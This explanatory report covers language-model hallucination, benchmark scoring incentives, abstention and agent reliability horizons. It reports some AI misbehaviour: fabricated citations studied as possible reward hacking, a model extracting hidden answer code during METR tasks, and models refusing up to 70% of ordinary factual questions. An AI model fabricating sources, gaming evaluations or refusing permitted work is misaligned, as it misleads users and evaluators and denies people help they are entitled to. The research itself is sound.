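Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats answering a question as an auction in which the different parts of a model, each with its own knowledge, bid to influence the answer. He lists four properties of an ideal response: the parts report their knowledge truthfully, the answer contains no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows. He proves that no method of combining the parts' knowledge can achieve all four when the parts compete over a fact they all hold.

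Karpowicz proves similar results for parts that report probabilities and for the transformer, the design behind most language models. The result for probabilities depends on a standard inequality. Suppose one part gives the right next word a probability of 90%, another gives it 10%, and the model averages them to 50%. A common penalty for forecasts is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word. The two parts have an average penalty of 1.20, but the combined forecast has a penalty of 0.69. Karpowicz interprets such gaps between the average and combined penalties as excess confidence.

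Karpowicz states that his theorem does not prove that the output is false. Excess confidence can accompany a correct answer, and the amount of excess depends on how one divides the model into parts. The theorem also does not show that every model must fail, or that a model must fail on every question.

His main example also shows how demanding the ideal is. A model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not about how the talks ended. An answer that states exactly this is truthful and uses all the information the model has, yet Karpowicz counts it as falling short because a user may find it unsatisfying. Most people who worry about hallucination would be happy with that answer. More usefully, Karpowicz points out that a program can sometimes verify that an answer follows from approved evidence, but the evidence itself may be wrong. Wrong evidence was behind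 many of the mistakes in the Washington Post's voter guides.

### Consequences for error rates in practice

None of these theorems sets a minimum error rate for a chatbot that can abstain and look things up. The theorems that give numbers assume the model is calibrated as a predictor of text, and developers give up that calibration when they train a model to withhold answers. The other theorems apply to worst cases that may be extremely rare. The theorems therefore don't support the idea that hallucination must level off at some percentage.

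The proofs do show a limit on how much a model can answer from memory. In the birthday example, no amount of training on the same text would raise the number of right answers much above 800 in 1,000, but the number of wrong answers could be anywhere from 0 to about 200, depending on how often the model guesses. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon loosely fit this pattern on AA-Omniscience, with similar accuracy but very different numbers of wrong answers, although nobody outside the companies knows which facts were in the models' training data.

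More training text may not help much with rare facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection becomes. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once. If the share of facts seen once stays constant, a larger pretrained model with more data would be just as likely to invent facts of this kind. This is a good reason to expect factual reliability to lag behind other abilities when a developer relies on scale alone.

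A search tool gets around this limit by adding facts after training. If search finds 100 of the 200 missing birthdays and the model abstains on the rest, the model answers 900 questions without error, provided that the sources are correct and it reports them accurately. But some birthdays are not published anywhere, so even a model with perfect search would need to abstain on those.

The abstaining model in these examples can identify exactly which birthdays were in its training data, whereas real models have only partial information about this. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal state, its word probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions. A model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones is probably the main practical limit on how far wrong answers can be reduced without losing many right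 ones. None of the theorems establishes how good that ability can become. Whether developers use it also depends on how tests score abstentions, which is the subject of the other half of the paper by Kalai and colleagues.

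## Tests of whether scoring rules teach models to guess

A test marked only right or wrong gives a model the same incentive to guess as training that rewards only the final answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test, whatever the model believes about the answer. Adding a search tool doesn't change this, since guessing can still earn points whenever the search fails. They argue that this is why models still hallucinate after the training that follows pretraining. Developers use test scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms, so they favour models that guess. The incentive is mathematically certain, but finding out how much it affects real models takes experiments.

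### The penalty that makes a guess unprofitable

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. That is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test-maker sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

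L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point (0.5/0.5) for a threshold of 50%, 3 points (0.75/0.25) for 75%, and 9 points (0.9/0.1) for 90%.

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

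A test-maker can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and none for an error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Neither method is new. OpenAI points out that several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so in the instructions.

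A small penalty for errors can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini with the small reasoning version of GPT-5, o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate but makes almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses more than about 0.04 points, the GPT-5 model ranks higher. With a 1-point penalty, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the GPT-5 model scores −4, both below the 0 that a program would score by always abstaining.

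### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine give no credit for abstaining. They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from dozens of fields. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model gives replies to real users a mark out of ten. But its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations.

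Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the criticism fits some better than others. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions such as avoiding commas, so "I don't know" would make little sense as a reply. But OpenAI and Google publish results on many of these tests, whereas tests designed to measure hallucination have had less influence. Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, which OpenAI quotes, found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". AA-Omniscience, which appeared after the survey, is an exception, since its hallucination rate counts towards Artificial Analysis' main index.

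### Telling models the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. Test-makers could add such a rule to existing benchmarks instead of building new ones. When unsure of an answer, a good model would then guess if told that errors carry no penalty and abstain if told that they carry a large one. Without a stated rule, no model can score best under every penalty unless it is always right.

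In February 2026 the researchers tried this with four leading models, each of which answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. They first averaged the scores of the two answers. They then applied a consistency check, in which each model compared its own two answers. If the answers agreed, the researchers kept the first one, and otherwise they recorded "I don't know". They ran the experiment with no scoring rule in the prompt, and again with stated rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points.

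The table gives results per 100 questions. The wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Consistency check | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score when told errors are free | Score when told the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 71 | 28 | 71 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 61 | 9 | 73 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 49 | 44 | 50 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 42 | 14 | 51 | 30 |
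| Grok 4 | No | 49 | 47 | 49 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 36 | 15 | 51 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37 | 30 | 46 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 34 | 20 | 47 | 17 |

With no rule stated, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Claude also missed some right answers through its own caution, leaving about a third of the questions unanswered. It got nine more right when the prompt told it to guess.

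Stating a penalty of 1 point improved every model's score even without the check. GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18, and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The models can therefore adjust to the stakes, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The check improved all the scores under stated rules, even when errors were free. The result for free errors is weaker than it looks. Abstaining is pointless in that case, so the researchers changed the procedure and had the model pick the better of its two answers. This gained one or two points, and a developer might gain as much the same way on an ordinary test.

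A smaller experiment in the same paper says more about what models know. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. When told to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The extra 62 answers per 100 questions therefore contained about 6 right ones and 56 wrong ones. GPT-5-mini had been right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but was right on only about 9% of those it had skipped. It was fairly good at choosing what to skip. (o4-mini, which answered almost everything under either prompt, barely changed.)

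All of these experiments change a model's instructions, not its training. They show that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but not that such scores taught the models to guess.

### Fake citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the idea that training encourages models to invent sources because graders reward answers that look well supported and rarely check the sources. Naboulsi looked for signs of this in models at different stages of training, and preregistered the study by publishing the hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting any data.

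The main experiment used twelve open models in three series. Each series has four successive models: a base model with only pretraining, one also trained to imitate example answers, one trained on people's or programs' preferences between answers, and the finished release. All twelve answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine under four different prompts. A third of the questions were about well-known sources, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no genuine source. Databases and a language model with web access were then used to check whether the cited works existed.

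Asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in models with further training. In base models the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because they stopped citing anything. When a prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, the share in the further-trained models was about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. Naboulsi later added three models, and one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations (72% against 48%). Including the three models reduced the gap between the effects on further-trained and base models from 47.8 to 41.5 percentage points.

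Two other results make the reward explanation less convincing. First, Naboulsi had predicted that further training would raise fabrication most on obscure sources, where an honest answer is hardest and the incentive to invent one is strongest. Fabrication on those questions did rise steeply, from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in finished ones, but the rise was not reliably steeper than on questions about well-known sources. Second, most of the change came before any training on preferences or rewards. The odds of fabrication were already ten times those of the base models after the imitation stage, and about seventeen times after each later stage. Models may have learned from examples that answers should have citations. Naboulsi also accepts that obedience could explain the effect of the prompt, since a model that follows instructions but can't look anything up has to invent something.

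The study does show that a careless grader would reward the behaviour. Naboulsi trained a simple program to judge answers by surface features, such as the number of citations and the plausibility of the journal names. The program scored the finished model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, so nearly all of the finished model's advantage came from having more citations.

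The exact rates are uncertain. In a check against hand-labelled citations, the automated judge caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Naboulsi labelled all the citations alone. The models had at most 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and none was a leading commercial system.

### The choice between answering and abstaining inside a model

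*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied the moment at which a model decides to answer. The team tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, some of which were unanswerable. For instance, some came with a passage that lacked the relevant fact, and others were multi-step questions for which the team had removed a necessary document.

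Before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every word it could write. The team took the highest score among ordinary openings and subtracted the highest score among openings such as "I don't know". A positive difference indicates that the model is about to answer, and this prediction matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. The difference tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that an answer was missing, but it was still positive for 27% of those questions.

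To find which components of a model affect whether it answers or abstains, the researchers attached an adjustable switch to each one and trained the switches together. About 5% of components in a typical model had an effect. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining tend to act later and often too weakly to reverse the decision. Amplifying the answering components enormously almost eliminated needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components just as much still left many false answers.

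The team then trained a small separate program to read these components and decide whether the model should answer. It chose correctly in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the models did unaided, and it also helped on two sets of questions it had not seen in training. Most of this gain came from reducing needless abstentions, which fell from 32% of answerable questions to 13%. If half the test questions were answerable, as the published averages suggest, false answers fell only from about 30% of unanswerable questions to about 25%.

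This work covers only questions that have no answer, whereas the usual failure on SimpleQA is a wrong answer to a question that has one. It also can't establish why the abstaining components are weak. Training that rewards answers could weaken them, but so could pretraining on text in which people seldom write "I don't know".

### Objections to penalising guesses

Users often prefer a rough answer to none. A bad guess about what an acronym stands for usually does little harm, but one about how many people a lift can carry could do a great deal. Open-rubric tests can reflect this difference by setting the penalty for wrong answers to zero where guesses are welcome. But Kalai and colleagues concede that in ordinary use, people rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to abstain whenever a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing everywhere else. And if users rate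 confident answers more highly and developers train on those ratings, better benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

Abstaining too often can also make a model less useful. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions on its hallucination tests. Opus 4 declined to write a short biography of the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, while OpenAI's o3 wrote one correctly. On questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses but also made many more errors.

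The Claude models do not seem to have gained much precision by declining questions. On SimpleQA, their ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's. If they had known as much as o3 and declined the questions they were least sure of, their ratio should have been clearly better, so they either knew less or declined the wrong questions. The models had no web access in these tests. OpenAI notes that such questions are almost trivial for current models when they can browse, so users would have seen far fewer refusals.

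A model that abstains gives up a point on every question it could have answered correctly, so a penalty for errors does not in itself favour this much caution. A high penalty is risky, though, when a model judges its own answers poorly. All four models in the SimpleQA experiment would have scored higher at penalties of 3 and 9 by declining every question, so training them on those scores might teach them to do that. It would probably be safer to start with a low penalty and raise it as the model gets better at spotting its own errors.

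One remaining objection is that a model can't admit ignorance unless it can detect it. GPT-5-mini's choice of questions to skip suggests that models can detect it to a useful degree. Naboulsi found further evidence inside one small model, where a simple classifier given one real and one fabricated citation would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. But a classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. A signal that works for one kind of error may not work for another, so developers may have to train for each kind separately.

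### How much is incentive and how much is missing knowledge

Most hallucinated facts require both a lack of knowledge and a tendency to guess. GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results give a rough idea of how much each contributes. When told to guess, the model got about 77 of every 100 questions wrong because it lacked knowledge that a different scoring rule would not supply. With no instruction to guess, it gave only 21 wrong answers, but also about six fewer right ones. Nearly three quarters of its potential errors therefore depended on its tendency to guess. It made the remaining 21 errors even though it was free to abstain, either because it couldn't distinguish them from its right answers or because it answered despite the risk of being wrong.

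The consistency check gave a similar result for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, removing about two thirds of their wrong answers but also 7 to 13 right answers per 100 questions. Guessing therefore seems to account for most wrong answers on very hard questions without web access, since models could avoid them by declining to answer, without learning anything new. It probably accounts for a smaller share of errors such as misreading a document, which don't come from a gap in knowledge that the model could detect.

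It is much less clear how far benchmarks created that willingness to guess. Naboulsi's results suggest that imitating example answers may be enough to create some of it. Developers can also reward abstention before leaderboards change, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 to admit that a task was impossible. The sharp fall in Gemini 4's wrong answers came within a year of the launch of AA-Omniscience, which penalises them. It could serve as a natural test of the theory if Google disclosed what it had changed in training.

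## Success rates on longer tasks and at stricter standards

Hallucination tests usually score one answer at a time, but an agent on a long task has many chances to go wrong, and one uncorrected error can spoil the whole result. METR, the nonprofit that evaluated o3, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. Its data also show whether the tasks agents complete fairly dependably are getting longer as fast as those they complete half the time.

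### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon. Version 1.1 of the test, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. This average is the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
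2. The agent attempts each task six times. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. On this curve, the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the task length doubles.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

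A two-hour horizon therefore measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The contractors start with little background knowledge, so a two-hour task would take a new employee two hours, but someone who knew the project might need much less.

### The 80% horizon has kept pace

The table gives METR's estimates for ten models on version 1.1.

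| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 min | 37 s | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 2024 | 20 min | 2 min | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 h | 10 min | 17% |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 13% |
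| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 19% |

In the 37 months from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew about 300-fold and the 50% horizon about 240-fold or more. Both doubled roughly every four and a half months. In the original METR paper, the two horizons also grew at nearly the same rate, but more slowly, doubling every 212 days at 50% and every 213 days at 80%. On these tasks, therefore, reliability has not risen more slowly than peak capability, at least up to a standard of 80%.

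The variation in the last column is probably mostly noise, so it is weak evidence that some developers are better than others at making agents dependable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. They found that fitting the same slope for every system predicted held-out results better than METR's original method, which gives each system its own slope. If all the slopes are equal, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system.

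The 80% horizon lags behind the 50% horizon even when both grow at the same rate. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is a little shorter than the 50% horizon GPT-5 had eight months earlier. Anyone who needs AI to succeed four times in five therefore has to wait most of a year after headlines report that it can do tasks of a given length.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives newer results from METR, published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon is still 10% to 20% of the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 4 to 8 hours.

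### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposes a much-discussed explanation of these figures, using a model from the study of radioactive decay. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, and that any failure ruins the task.

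Let h be this hazard rate and t the length of the task. Divide the task into n short pieces, each with a chance of failure of ht/n. The agent gets through all of them with probability (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−ht) as the pieces get shorter. The 50% horizon, T50, is the length at which this probability equals one half, so h is ln 2/T50 and

success rate = 2^(−t/T50)

The horizon for any other success rate p follows from this:

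horizon at p = T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of T50 (0.32), the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

In this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a one-hour task has an 81% chance on a two-hour task and a 66% chance on a four-hour one. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also explains the equal growth rates, because halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every standard.

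When Ord wrote, METR's figures for the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the 0.32 implied by a constant hazard, given the uncertainty in the data. The revised test lowered the model's ratio to 0.17. None of the ten models in the table reaches 0.32, and most have half that or less, so agents do worse on shorter tasks than a constant hazard would imply.

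### A hazard that falls with task length

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one number, the shape parameter k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

This is Ord's constant-hazard model when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model he tested. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because an extra parameter always improves the fit.

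Ord puts k at about 0.6 for most agents. At that value, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the distance into the task doubles. The table below compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 99% horizon | 14 min | 50 s |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 96% | 88% |
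| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% |

For the 80% horizon, (t/16)^0.6 must equal 0.322, which gives t = 16 × 0.322^(1/0.6), or 2.4 hours. For the 99% horizon, 0.0145 replaces 0.322.

METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, lies between the two curves but closer to the Weibull. METR gives only a minimum for the model's 50% horizon. If the true value is about 20 hours, the Weibull curve matches the 80% figure almost exactly.

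There is no comparable measurement at 99%. METR's logistic curve, which passes through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, reaches 99% at about 4 minutes. Three curves that are all reasonable in the middle of the data put the 99% horizon of much the same agent at 14 minutes, at 4 minutes and at 50 seconds. Ord reports a larger difference between the fitted curves, with the Weibull's 99% horizon only a twentieth of the logistic one. The logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible in advance. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

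The choice of curve affects estimates of when AI systems will perform long tasks dependably. For the 99% horizon to reach today's 50% horizon, every horizon must double about six times under a constant hazard and about ten times under the Weibull curve. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, this would take a little under two years or about three years, respectively. At the original paper's seven-month pace, it would take about three and a half years or six. Both estimates assume that k stays the same. Ord notes that k has changed little as models improved, and that nearly all the progress came from a lower hazard at every stage of a task. METR also expects horizons at stricter standards to follow a similar trend. If so, users who need 99% reliability will wait years for the task lengths now reported at 50%, but the ratio between the two horizons will not grow.

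### What a falling hazard may mean

METR's data record whether a run succeeded, but not when it went wrong. The falling hazard comes from comparing success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones, so it can't establish that agents become more careful as they go or recover from early mistakes.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within each half. It succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant across the whole set, it would succeed on 28% of four-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 45%, and nearly all of those successes are on the easier half. Ord pointed out this possibility in his original essay.

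There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ this much. METR examined a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon on the original test. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. This is consistent with the Princeton finding that most failures recur when an agent repeats a task.

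### When earlier errors cause new ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied errors within a single run. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up the numbers for certain words and add them to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests only how well a model carries out a plan it already has.

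Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot repair a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. With 99.5% it reaches 138 steps, and with 99.9% it reaches 693. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks like stagnation. The experiment supported this, as larger models kept the total correct for far more turns than smaller ones that were almost perfect on a single turn.

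This is an important reason not to infer slow progress from a flat accuracy curve. It also shows why people who use agents for long tasks notice small error rates that single questions would hardly reveal.

In the same experiment, accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. Models tend to do worse on long inputs, so the researchers varied the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns while keeping its length the same. The models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before each answer largely did.

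In Sinha's experiment the hazard rises during a run, whereas in METR's data it falls with task length. The findings are compatible because an agent that writes software can run its code, see an error message and fix the fault, while the models in Sinha's experiment received no such signal. METR's comparison also mixes easy and hard tasks. An agent's undetected error can do more damage than the constant-hazard model implies, because it can lead to others. Some researchers try to prevent this by having several copies of a model vote on each step.

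### Few long tasks and some faulty ones

Horizons for the newest models are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. When it introduced version 1.1, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and estimated the times for the others. It warns that version 1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central estimate of about 12 hours literally.

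The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individuals' times typically differ.

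Faulty tasks matter most at strict standards. Suppose bugs make 5% of tasks of every length impossible, and an agent has a true 50% horizon of 16 hours and a constant hazard. Its measured 50% horizon would be only slightly too low, at 14.8 hours. Its 80% horizon would fall from 5 hours 9 minutes to about 4 hours, and it would have no 99% horizon at all, since it would fail at least 5% of even the shortest tasks. This is one reason METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Another is that METR would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to get reliable human times for.

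Faulty tasks could therefore make agents look less dependable than they are, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Under a constant hazard, about one task in eight would have to be impossible to reduce the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.32 to the 0.16 or so that METR typically finds. That would be a lot for a test METR has already repaired. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on version 1.1 of the test, notes that METR removed flawed tasks for that version, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio fell.

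Cheating can distort the results in the opposite direction. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR says its estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats such runs.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for these systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in success rates greatly changes the estimated horizon.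 A 99% horizon of 14 minutes would fall in this range, so even a much larger set of tasks might not give a precise estimate.

### Real work inside the laboratories

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic test of whether the result is correct. Most jobs have neither, and METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole rather than with an automatic test.

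*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use with an estimate for the best models on METR's scale, which Naam converts from another index of AI ability. The conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal 80% horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

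These ratios overstate the effect of messier work because they compare the best models of the time with the models in the companies' data. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The converted estimate is also not a METR measurement, but the gap is too large for the conversion alone to explain. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. The 80% horizon may therefore have kept pace on self-contained tasks with automatic scoring but not on the work that laboratories most want to automate.

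### How people do on the same tasks

METR's human contractors also fall short of a 99% success rate. In the original data, they succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and a little over 20% of 12-hour tasks. Ord's first model, which assumes a constant hazard, would have predicted about 6% at 12 hours, so human success falls off much more slowly than the model implies. Hamilton estimates k at 0.37 for people, well below the 0.6 typical of agents. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

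Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the human curve combines results from contractors of different ability, which makes the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant for each person.

The human figures also show the danger of extending these curves too far. A Weibull curve with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a k of 0.37 predicts that people succeed on 22% of 12-hour tasks, in line with the data. But it also predicts an 80% horizon of about 4 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. No task is that short, so the curve must be wrong for very short tasks, and a curve fitted to agents could be wrong there too.

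Human failures also affect the agents' scores. METR calculates a task's length from successful human attempts only, so a task that half the contractors failed is assigned the same length as one that everybody completed in the same time. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

This does not mean that agents are as dependable as a professional in an ordinary job. METR asks its contractors to finish as quickly as possible, and they lack the background knowledge that employees build up, so they probably fail more often than people who know the project and have time to check their work.

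## The cost of each further nine of reliability

The wait for agents that succeed 99% or 99.9% of the time depends partly on how much work each further nine takes. Andrej Karpathy gave the best-known estimate in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Explaining his "march of nines", he said that "every single nine is the same amount of work", meaning that going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He guessed that Tesla's self-driving team gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months, but he gave no failure rates to support this.

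### Equal cost or rising cost

Some engineers make the stronger claim that each nine takes more effort than the last. In *The March of Nines*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes both the workplace folklore that every nine takes the same effort and the claim by some technologists that each takes ten times as much as the one before. He argues that in either case a team can't reach the next nine by doing more of what it already does, and needs new kinds of backup, monitoring and organisation.

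The two claims have very different consequences. If E is the total work done so far and c is the work per nine, Karpathy's claim means that

failure rate = starting failure rate × 10^(−E/c)

so failures fall exponentially with effort. If each nine instead costs ten times the last, the failure rate is roughly inversely proportional to total effort, and halving it means doubling everything spent so far.

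Getting a date from either claim requires assuming how fast effort grows. Suppose a team has reached 90% and would need one year at its present size to reach 99%. The table shows how long the team would take to add four nines and reach 99.999%.

| | Effort stays constant | Effort doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Each nine costs the same | 4 years | 1.9 years |
| Each nine costs ten times the last | 1,111 years | 9.6 years |

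If each nine takes the same amount of work and effort keeps doubling, the fourth nine arrives only three and a half months after the third. Karpathy's claim is therefore compatible with very fast progress in a field where spending grows as quickly as it does in AI. A steady pace of nines per year doesn't show which claim is right, because it could result from constant effort if each nine takes the same amount of work, or from exponentially growing effort if each nine takes ten times as much work as the last.

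### The record of self-driving cars

Karpathy takes many of his intuitions from self-driving cars, where demonstrations came decades before products. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo gave Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto that he remembers as perfect. Waymo's cars did not complete their first million miles with nobody at the wheel until early 2023. In those miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions that drivers would normally report to the police.

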